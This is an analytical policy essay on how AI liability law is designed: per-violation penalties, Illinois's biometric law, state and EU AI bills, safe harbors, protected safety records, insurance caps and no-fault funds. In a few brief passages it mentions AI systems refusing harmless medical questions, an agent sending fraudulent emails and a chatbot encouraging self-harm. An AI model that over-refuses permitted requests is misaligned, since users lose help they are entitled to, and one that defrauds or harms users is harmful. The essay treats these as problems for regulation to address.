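Suppose a developer releases an update that accidentally stops its chatbot from telling users that it is not human. A million conversations take place without the notice, and each causes $2 of harm, for a total of $2 million. If the chance of enforcement is 10%, the h/p rule sets the penalty at $20 per conversation, or $20 million in total. A penalty of $5,000 per conversation would total $5 billion, 250 times as much.

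A $5,000 penalty for a $2 harm would be right only if the chance of enforcement were 1 in 2,500. A chance that low is less realistic for the developer, which made one mistake, because anyone who discovers it can find all million breaches in the same records. It might be realistic if a million landlords each forgot to give one tenant a notice, because the authorities would catch very few of them.

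Suppose each update has a 5% chance of containing this fault, and a check before release would always catch it. The check prevents an average of $100,000 of harm, but it saves the developer 0.05 × 0.1 × $5 billion = $25 million in expected penalties. The developer would pay up to $25 million for the check. If no check were available, the developer might withdraw a service that earned less than $25 million.

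This assumes that the developer can pay. A developer with $1 billion would owe everything it has after 200,000 conversations, and the penalty would then give it no reason to restore the notice quickly.

### The Illinois biometric law

The closest real test is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must explain why in writing and get their written consent. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or for their actual damages if those are higher.

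No one sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law until 2015 (Ferrero, 2025, *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights*). In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Federal cases rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020 (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025, *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*).

The law did not make clear whether scanning the same finger twice was one violation or two. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use the computers. She alleged that the company first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after the law took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation, and so was every transmission to the outside company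 that checked the scans.

White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million per worker. The dissenting judges argued that workers lose control of a fingerprint only once, whether the company scans it "a few times or one million times". The majority replied that it had to follow the statute's wording. But it said that damages were discretionary and that nothing in the law suggested an intent to financially destroy a business, and it asked the legislature to reconsider.

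In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. If White Castle had recklessly collected 9,500 workers' fingerprints, it would now owe at most $47.5 million for the collection. A federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that the amendment also applies to cases that were pending when it passed, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

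The dissent's view fits the harm better, but if penalties are counted by person instead of by scan, an employer that has scanned everyone without consent can continue for another five years without raising the maximum penalty. The majority in *Cothron* quoted a federal court's warning that companies would have "little incentive to course correct" if later violations had no legal consequences.

### Withdrawal and compliance

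Several companies withheld products or features from Illinois. Trusted Reviews reported that Sony did not sell its $2,900 robot dog Aibo there because a camera in the dog's nose learns to recognise members of the household. Google sells its Nest cameras in Illinois without familiar-face recognition. When a customer asked for the feature on Google's support forum (Darkeclipse, 2022), the company replied that it had disabled it because of state law.

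These withdrawals are good evidence that the law affected what people could buy, but they don't show that the method of counting was responsible. Google had disabled the Nest feature before *Cothron*. A company also can't get written consent from everyone who approaches a doorbell camera, so it might withhold the feature even if the penalty were small. ABA Journal's *Google app feature matching selfies to art is blocked in 2 states* reports that Google withheld another feature from both Illinois and Texas. Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so private lawsuits don't fully explain the withdrawals.

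Other companies changed how they used people's data. In 2020 Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from social media to build a face-recognition service, said it was cancelling the accounts of all its private customers. Hartzog reports in *BIPA* that it did so to avoid an injunction and large damages under the Illinois law. This looks like what the law was meant to achieve, since the people in the photos had never agreed to their use. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit under the same law and later deleted more than a billion face templates, according to *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022). The deletion probably protected many people outside Illinois, though lawsuits may not have been Facebook's only reason for it.

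Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, found that about 88% of suits, unlike the one against Facebook, concerned employees who scanned their fingerprints to clock in and out. An employer can comply cheaply by publishing a policy and asking each new worker to sign a form. An enormous penalty does little damage when companies can comply cheaply and be sure they have done so, because careful companies never pay it. The danger is greater when a company can't be sure that it has complied, or can't comply without dropping the product.

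Harger, who works for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argues that lawyers benefited most. In eight consumer settlements, people who filed claims received an average of $506 per case, while each law firm received an average of $11.5 million. That comparison is somewhat misleading because a firm represents a whole class of people. Lawyers typically received 20% to 40% of each settlement.

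After the 2024 amendment, filings fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to figures from the law firm Duane Morris reported in TMA News' *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. This suggests that lawyers respond strongly to the size of the possible award, but it doesn't show whether companies became more or less careful. To find out, researchers could survey employers that use fingerprint clocks and compare how many had collected signed consent forms before and after the amendment. They could also check whether companies have restored the products they withheld.

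### How AI laws and bills count

AI legislation varies widely in what it penalises and how much a company could owe.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty | What might count as one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5607 | In committee | $5,000 per violation; users may also sue for actual damages | A conversation, a user or a company practice |
| New Jersey A5090 | In committee | $20,000 per violation | A harmful output or a failure to prevent many of them |
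| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | In force | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | A missed notice, a conversation or a user |
| California SB 53, on the most capable models | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report an incident |
| New York RAISE Act, on the most capable models | Signed in December 2025 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Failing to file a required report, or making a false statement |
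| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Commission can impose fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The maximum does not depend on the number of conversations |

A5607 would also give chatbot providers a strict duty not to injure users, as Giella reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026). The $5,000 penalties are separate from that duty and apply to breaches of specified requirements, such as the limits on using chat logs for advertising. Multiplying $5,000 by the number of injuries would therefore misstate a provider's liability. An injured user would have to prove actual damages, as under the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill with the same strict duty.

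New Jersey's bill follows a model bill from three advocacy groups. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) sets out that model, which limits some of the fixed sums more carefully. It requires a chatbot to tell users that it is not human at the start of a conversation, every hour after that and whenever they ask. A user could recover $5,000 in total for all breaches of the rules on notices and professional advice, but $5,000 for each breach of the privacy rules. If a company trained an AI model on 400 of a teenager's conversations, a court might award $5,000 or $2 million, depending on whether it counted one breach for the teenager or one for each conversation.

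The limit on missed notices prevents one user from collecting millions, but it does not limit the total. If a million people each did not receive a notice and all of them sued, the company could still owe $5 billion. A third New Jersey bill, *NJ A4732*, has no such limit in its penalty clause. It would require AI companions to give a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, with a penalty of $15,000 per violation. Omitting all three required notices in a seven-hour conversation could cost $45,000.

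A5090, the New Jersey Legislature's *GAI Accountability Act* (2026), concerns more serious conduct. It would penalise a company that fails to prevent its AI from doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion, fraud or certain crimes against children if a human did them. It would also cover an AI helping a user commit those crimes, unless similar information is publicly available elsewhere. A company could defend itself by proving that it made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation. This makes the bill's standard close to negligence, with the burden of proof on the developer.

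A5090 does not define a violation. If an AI agent sent 50,000 fraudulent emails, a court could count one violation and impose a $20,000 penalty, or count each email as a violation and impose $1 billion. If the emails cost their victims $5 million, the first penalty would be far too low on its own and the second would be 200 times the harm. Another New Jersey bill, summarised by BillTrack50, does define a violation for certain simulated relationships with AI. Each instance of designing, developing, marketing or making one available would be a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000. That definition doesn't settle whether making one product available to a million people is one instance or a million.

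SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much less likely to produce absurd totals, because a company publishes one safety framework rather than one per user. But a $1 million penalty may be too small. If a developer would lose $20 million by delaying a release for a week to follow its own framework, paying the penalty would be much cheaper, apart from the damage to its reputation. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. That should be large enough to influence its decisions and is unlikely to bankrupt it. Because turnover reflects a company's ability to pay rather than the harm it did, the Commission still has to choose a suitable amount below the maximum.

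Fixed penalties may also change which precautions developers take. A developer that owes $5,000 for every missed notice but only occasionally pays damages for a suicide may assign its best engineers to the notices. Hartzog considers the Illinois law very effective, but he has a related complaint that companies can comply by getting people to click "I Agree", which doesn't necessarily make their data any safer.

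### Why legislatures use fixed sums

Fixed sums let people sue over harms that would otherwise be too small to justify a lawsuit or too hard to prove. Hartzog points out that criminals may keep stolen data for years before using it, and their victims often don't know which company lost it. Nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $2 from a chatbot developer, so if a law allowed only actual damages, the developer might reasonably expect never to pay.

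This also complicates the $20 penalty in the example, because the chance of enforcement depends partly on the size of the award. With a million victims, the award would be $20 million, and a lawyer taking 30% would earn $6 million. With 1,000 victims, the lawyer would earn $6,000 and probably refuse the case. A fixed $5,000 per victim would raise the smaller award from $20,000 to $5 million, far above the $2,000 of harm but enough to get the case into court. Fixed sums are therefore easier to defend for violations that affect few people. Making the losing company pay the victims' legal fees, as the Illinois law allows, would reduce the need for such large sums.

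Hartzog also doubts that regulators could replace private lawsuits, because attorneys general have limited resources and many other responsibilities. He notes that Facebook's share price rose 2% after the Federal Trade Commission announced a $5 billion fine against the company for privacy failures, which suggests that a large penalty is not necessarily excessive.

Defenders of fixed sums add that companies rarely pay the maximum. In the first trial under the Illinois law, a jury awarded $228 million against BNSF Railway, or $5,000 for each of 45,600 truck drivers. The judge later threw out the amount because damages were discretionary, and the company settled for $75 million. Meta settled with the states for about 1% of what it said they were demanding.

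Discretion reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a small chance of the full penalty can dominate a company's calculations. Suppose that after finding the million breaches, a court has a 99% chance of awarding a sensible $20 million and a 1% chance of awarding $5 billion. The expected award is $69.8 million, about three and a half times the sensible amount. A company may also settle a weak claim rather than accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

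### Drafting choices

In the chatbot example, suppose that the million conversations involved 200,000 users and that the fault lasted 30 days.

| Rule | Total penalty | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per conversation | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $5,000 per user | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $5,000 per day | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| $5,000 per faulty update | $5,000 | $500 |
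| $5,000 per user, up to ten times the total harm | $20 million | $2 million |

The unit of count matters most, because it changes the total by a factor of a million. But none of the four units produces a sensible penalty without a cap. The cap in the last row makes the expected payment equal to the harm, though a court would have to estimate the harm, and fixed sums are supposed to avoid that. Estimating an average for all users should be easier than proving what each one lost. A flat cap would be simpler, but it would be too low for some violations and too high for others.

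Requiring that the company knew about the breach would protect a developer that made an honest mistake, but it would also reward developers for not checking, as the early rules on websites did. Applying the penalty when the company knew or should have known would avoid most of that problem. Illinois also sets lower penalties for negligence than for recklessness, so a company that checks and still makes a mistake owes less than one that ignores the law.

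A chance to cure gives a company time to fix a breach before it owes the penalty. This suits AI unusually well because a developer can often correct a setting for every user within days. But if fixing the breach cancelled the whole penalty, the developer could save money by doing nothing until somebody complained. A legislature could instead charge a low, capped sum for breaches before the complaint and the full amount for each day the breach continued afterwards. Unlike Illinois's limit of one recovery per person, the daily charge would also give the company a reason to end the breach.

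Who may sue affects both the chance of enforcement and the chance of an extreme award. An attorney general can ignore a harmless technical breach, but a private lawyer may sue over it on behalf of a million people. Private lawyers can also leave a penalty unused for years, as they did in Illinois before 2015. Private lawsuits seem reasonable where the law caps the total penalty and states clearly what a company must do. Otherwise, leaving enforcement to the attorney general is safer.

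## Ways to set liability so that safety work pays

Limiting how penalties add up does not address developers that avoid testing or could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. To deal with similar problems in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, legislatures have often given companies benefits such as immunity or secrecy in return for safety work. How well such a bargain works depends on the safety work it requires.

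### Safe harbors

A safe harbor limits a company's liability if it meets stated conditions. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause a $200 billion disaster. Under strict liability, it chooses the basic safety regime, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster, at a total expected cost of $60 million. If a law freed the developer from liability if it adopted the advanced regime, it would pay only the $50 million for that regime, and the chance of disaster would halve. Negligence can achieve the same result, but only if the developer is fairly sure that a jury will accept the advanced regime as reasonable, whereas a safe harbor settles that in advance.

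The developer would turn down a safe harbor that required the $200 million comprehensive regime. If the law required only a published safety plan costing $1 million, the developer would publish the plan and drop its other precautions, and the chance of disaster would rise to 2%.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a federal safe harbor, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. It would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI in work for a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a model card describing the system's training, testing and limits. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures. The immunity would cover carelessness but not recklessness or wilful misconduct. According to the Office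 of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly.

A patient could still sue the doctor. That makes some sense in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where making the doctor liable works well if the doctor can observe how accurate the system is. A good model card would help the doctor do so. But the bill would only require developers to describe their systems, without requiring them to make improvements. A developer could report that its system misses one dangerous drug interaction in 50 and keep its immunity unless a court considered this reckless.

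The RISE Act could also discourage testing. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new kind of failure, so a developer that did not look for failures would have nothing to update. Its model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of competitors, but that helps only if the competitors test thoroughly. In the earlier testing example, a developer that had immunity regardless would lose $3 million by testing for the hazard and fixing it, but would gain $3 million if immunity depended on doing both. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

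Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or have done something on its own that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer that had published and followed a safety protocol, and published a report on the model, would be liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would write the protocol itself. The bill lists subjects for the protocol to cover, including "whether and how" the developer uses outside evaluators, but sets no minimum for any of them.

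A developer would also count as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models. Those routes could bring real scrutiny, but a developer could avoid it by relying on its own protocol.

Under SB 3444's threshold, a careless developer would owe damages if its model caused 99 deaths but nothing if it caused 100. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses a similar threshold to impose strict liability instead. SB 3444 would also do little to keep useful products available, because most of the lawsuits that might lead a developer to withdraw a chatbot concern an injury to one person. It would mainly reduce liability for catastrophes, where developers that cannot pay the damages are already underdeterred.

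In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) quotes Weil calling the bill "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for very little. Lior told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also opposed the bill. OpenAI at first defended the bill's approach, and Cutinello, writing for The Daily Line, called it an OpenAI initiative. But Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reports that an OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate in May 2026 that the company did not support the safe harbor and had only stayed silent about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another bill, which required independent audits.

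The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor signed a different law that requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported.

California's SB 813 became law without the safe harbor it originally contained. In the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI systems. A developer could have defeated any claim over an injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct, by showing that its system was certified at the time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) that each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, Fathom,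 hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers.

A later version replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Plaintiffs could have rebutted the presumption. It would have protected developers much less than it may seem, because a plaintiff who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness.

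StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 in September 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405. The official summary of SB 813 no longer mentions protection from liability. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a way to designate organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks by 2028. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from checking AI systems for compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared that California's standards would add to a patchwork of rules. A developer that passes an audit can still show the result to a jury as evidence of reasonable care, so audits could reduce its liability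 even without a safe harbor.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* gives makers of medical devices something close to a safe harbor if their devices have passed the FDA's strictest review. This condition is demanding, since the review usually involves clinical trials, but a patient injured by an approved device may recover nothing. No American agency reviews AI models in this way, so a safe harbor for AI would probably depend on private auditors.

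The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic for evaluators who have no financial interest in the developer. These evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish their disagreements with the company. A safe harbor that required passing such a review would be much harder to qualify for than the one in SB 3444.

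The review would also have to count refusals of harmless questions. A model that answers no medical questions gives no dangerous medical advice, so a standard that measured only dangerous answers would reward over-refusal. An auditor could require the model to refuse dangerous requests and to answer, for example, 95% of a set of harmless medical questions.

### Protecting safety records

A legislature can protect the results of safety work without removing the underlying liability. The best-known example comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report such incidents. Many were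 reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

NASA removes names from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to several thousand a month, although air traffic also grew.

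Denmark offers a clearer comparison. After a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported incidents, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Many of the new reports concerned minor events, but reports of aircraft flying too close together also roughly tripled. The increase is good evidence that fear of punishment had kept controllers from reporting, but it does not show how many accidents the extra reports prevented. Passengers lost little in either country, because the schemes mainly protect pilots and controllers from punishment and do not give airlines immunity from lawsuits.

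The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 takes away more of injured people's access to evidence. An American hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns across many hospitals. A patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain that analysis, although the patient's medical records remain available. The US health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with such an organisation. Most of those hospitals said its feedback had helped to prevent further mistakes. But they were judging a service they had chosen, and the figures do not show how many mistakes they would have reported without the act.

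Patients, however, may lose the best explanation of what went wrong. Florida's voters considered this loss too great, and in 2004 they gave patients a right to see hospitals' records of harmful incidents. The Florida Supreme Court held in 2017 that the federal act did not override this right.

An AI version could protect a developer's tests and failure analyses but leave conversations and usage logs available to plaintiffs. In the testing example, the developer would no longer fear fivefold damages, so it would test. The same protection would also help a company that released a companion chatbot after finding that it encouraged self-harm. A legislature could avoid most of that problem by protecting only records of hazards that the developer reported to a regulator and fixed within a set time.

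In US federal courts, Rule of Evidence 407 prevents a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was careless or that its product was defective. The plaintiff can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the defendant denies this.

California's version of the rule does not apply to strict products liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence. A jury in *Raine* might therefore hear about safeguards that OpenAI added after the teenager's death. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that medical device companies held back redesigns during litigation, which gives some reason to doubt the court's assumption. Extending the federal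 rule to these cases would hurt plaintiffs less than hiding test results would, because a later repair is weaker evidence of what the developer knew at the time.

### Extra damages for not investigating

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider the reverse approach of making ignorance more expensive. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk.

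In the testing example, the developer expected to pay $6 million without a test and $9 million with one, because the test record multiplied its damages by five. If the law doubled damages for developers that had not tested, skipping the test would cost $12 million, so the developer would test.

Extra damages work only if somebody wins a lawsuit. They would have changed nothing for Wagner's chemical manufacturers, whose victims could not prove what had made them ill. The approach therefore suits an agent that steals money better than a companion chatbot that might leave people isolated after years of use, because theft is usually discovered. For hidden harms, a regulator would have to penalise companies for failing to test, without waiting for anybody to prove an injury.

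A court would also have to decide which risks the developer should have investigated, and hindsight could distort that decision too. Developers might respond by commissioning superficial reviews of every risk they can think of. The closest American precedent suggests that courts can be hard to convince. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have offered lower fines to companies with effective crime-prevention programmes. Over the next 30 years, only 11 of almost 5,000 convicted organisations received that reduction. Companies with good programmes may commit fewer crimes or avoid prosecution, so the incentive could still have worked.

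For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan also suggests making officers and directors pay compensation themselves if their company had not hired independent evaluators. This could help when the company is judgment-proof, because an executive with $300 million outside the company keeps that money when the company goes bankrupt, but could lose it under this rule. The law would have to stop the company from buying insurance that paid on the executive's behalf.

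A developer could also face penalties for not using a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster. This would spread good precautions quickly but could also spread wasteful ones. A rich developer might adopt an expensive precaution partly because its competitors could not afford to copy it.

### Caps and compulsory insurance

Congress capped liability to bring private companies into nuclear power. In the 1950s, manufacturers and utilities were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million.

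Reactor operators have since taken over the government's share. Each must now buy $500 million of insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute that inspects and rates every plant, though fear of stricter regulation was probably a motive too.

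The effect of a cap on safety depends on its size and on whether insurers can observe a company's precautions. The table shows the total cost, in millions of dollars, for the earlier example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible $200 billion disaster, including precautions, expected damages and insurance.

| Rule | No precautions | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Developer's choice |
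|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without a cap or insurance | 100 | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
| Liability capped at $500 million | 10 | 15 | 52.5 | 200.5 | No precautions |
| Liability capped at $50 billion and fully insured, with a premium equal to the insurer's expected payment | 1,000 | 510 | 300 | 250 | Comprehensive |
| Liability capped at $50 billion and fully insured, with a premium of $500 million for every developer | 500 | 510 | 550 | 700 | No precautions |

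A low cap makes the developer less careful than it would be without one. Compulsory insurance can lead the developer to choose the best regime, even though it has only $5 billion, because it pays for the risk before the disaster. But if every developer pays the same premium, this developer drops all its precautions because the insurer would bear the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Well-priced insurance could still drive a developer out of the market. In the example, a developer would withdraw a model that earned less than $250 million. This would be overdeterrence only if the model's total benefits exceeded $400 million, the cost of the comprehensive regime plus the remaining harm.

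In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so his employer could benefit from compulsory insurance. He argues that insurers can help most where developers could not pay for the harm they cause, are racing one another for customers, or are overconfident. He thinks insurers can help less with ordinary product injuries, because customers already put pressure on the manufacturer.

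Insurers also have to use their influence over developers. They can inspect a developer, charge it more for taking risks, pay for safety research, or refuse to cover it. But insurers in other industries have underpriced their policies to win customers, and have sometimes encouraged companies to hide information or follow checklists that did little for safety.

Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement to insure ordinary AI risks. He would instead require a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, so that they form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer would not have to compete by lowering its standards, and each developer would share the cost of the others' accidents, as nuclear operators do. He would also bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. A mutual could still be too lenient if all its owners wanted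 to release models quickly, so a regulator would probably have to supervise its standards.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. Cyber insurers had years of claims to study but still struggled to tell which security measures prevented losses, partly because hackers kept changing their methods. Insurers often relied on questionnaires that their customers filled in. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers in charge of responding to a breach often discouraged investigators from writing a report, because a plaintiff might obtain it. Insurance did not prevent this, and insurers often chose the lawyers.

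Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020, and many began requiring customers to log in with more than a password. Waiting for large losses would be a much worse way to learn about AI catastrophes. An AI insurer would have to rely on tests and minor incidents instead, and it would face the same disagreement among experts as a jury using Weil's formula.

Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A law requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban. To avoid that, the government might have to provide some of the insurance itself, as it did for nuclear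 power in 1957.

### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless, and usually limits their right to sue. The tax that funds the federal vaccine scheme does not vary with a manufacturer's safety record, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make their vaccines safer.

Workers' compensation pays Americans injured at work, and many employers pay more for it when their workers have more injuries. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. A fund can therefore encourage safety if each company's payments depend on its safety record.

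An AI fund would be most useful for losses too small to justify a lawsuit, like the $50,000 broken leg. But it would have to decide which injuries AI had caused. The vaccine scheme lists certain injuries and presumes that a vaccine caused them if they appear within a set time. Nobody could write a similar list for suicide or isolation, which have many causes. A fund would be better suited to injuries whose cause can be found in an AI system's records, such as an unauthorised payment or a wrong dose.

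The method of funding also affects refusals. Charges based on the claims against each developer would encourage over-refusal, just as lawsuits do. A flat charge per user would avoid that problem but give developers no reason to prevent injuries.

### Which design helps with which problem

The table compares the likely effects of these designs with those of ordinary liability. It includes the punitive damages Weil proposes and limits on how courts count violations.

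| Design | Withdrawal of useful products | Over-refusal | Avoidance of testing | Underdeterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor that requires a demanding independent audit | Helps | Helps if the audit counts refusals of harmless requests | Helps if the audit includes thorough tests | Helps if the standard requires more care than liability would produce |
| Safe harbor for publishing documents | The RISE Act would help with professional tools; SB 3444 would do little | The RISE Act would help with professional tools; SB 3444 would do little | Can make it worse, because immunity does not depend on testing | Makes it worse |
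| Protection for safety records | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Makes it worse if victims lose evidence they need |
| Extra damages for not investigating | Can make it worse if courts expect too many tests | Little effect | Helps if victims can win without the missing tests | Helps if the developer can pay |
| Low cap on liability | Helps | Little effect | Reduces both the cost and the reward of finding a hazard | Makes it worse |
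| High cap with compulsory insurance | Can make it worse if cover is expensive or unavailable | Little effect | Helps if insurers require tests | Helps if premiums depend on precautions |
| No-fault fund with a flat charge | Helps | Helps | Removes the legal penalty for testing but gives no reward | Makes it worse |
| No-fault fund with charges based on claims | Helps by reducing legal costs | Can make it worse | Helps if tests do not affect who can claim | Helps with injuries too small for a lawsuit |
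| Weil's punitive damages | Make it worse if juries overestimate the risk | Little effect | Can make it worse, because tests provide evidence of the risk | Help if smaller accidents come first and the developer can pay |
| Limits on counting violations | Help | Little effect | Help if a check could reveal many past violations | Make it worse if the limit is too low |
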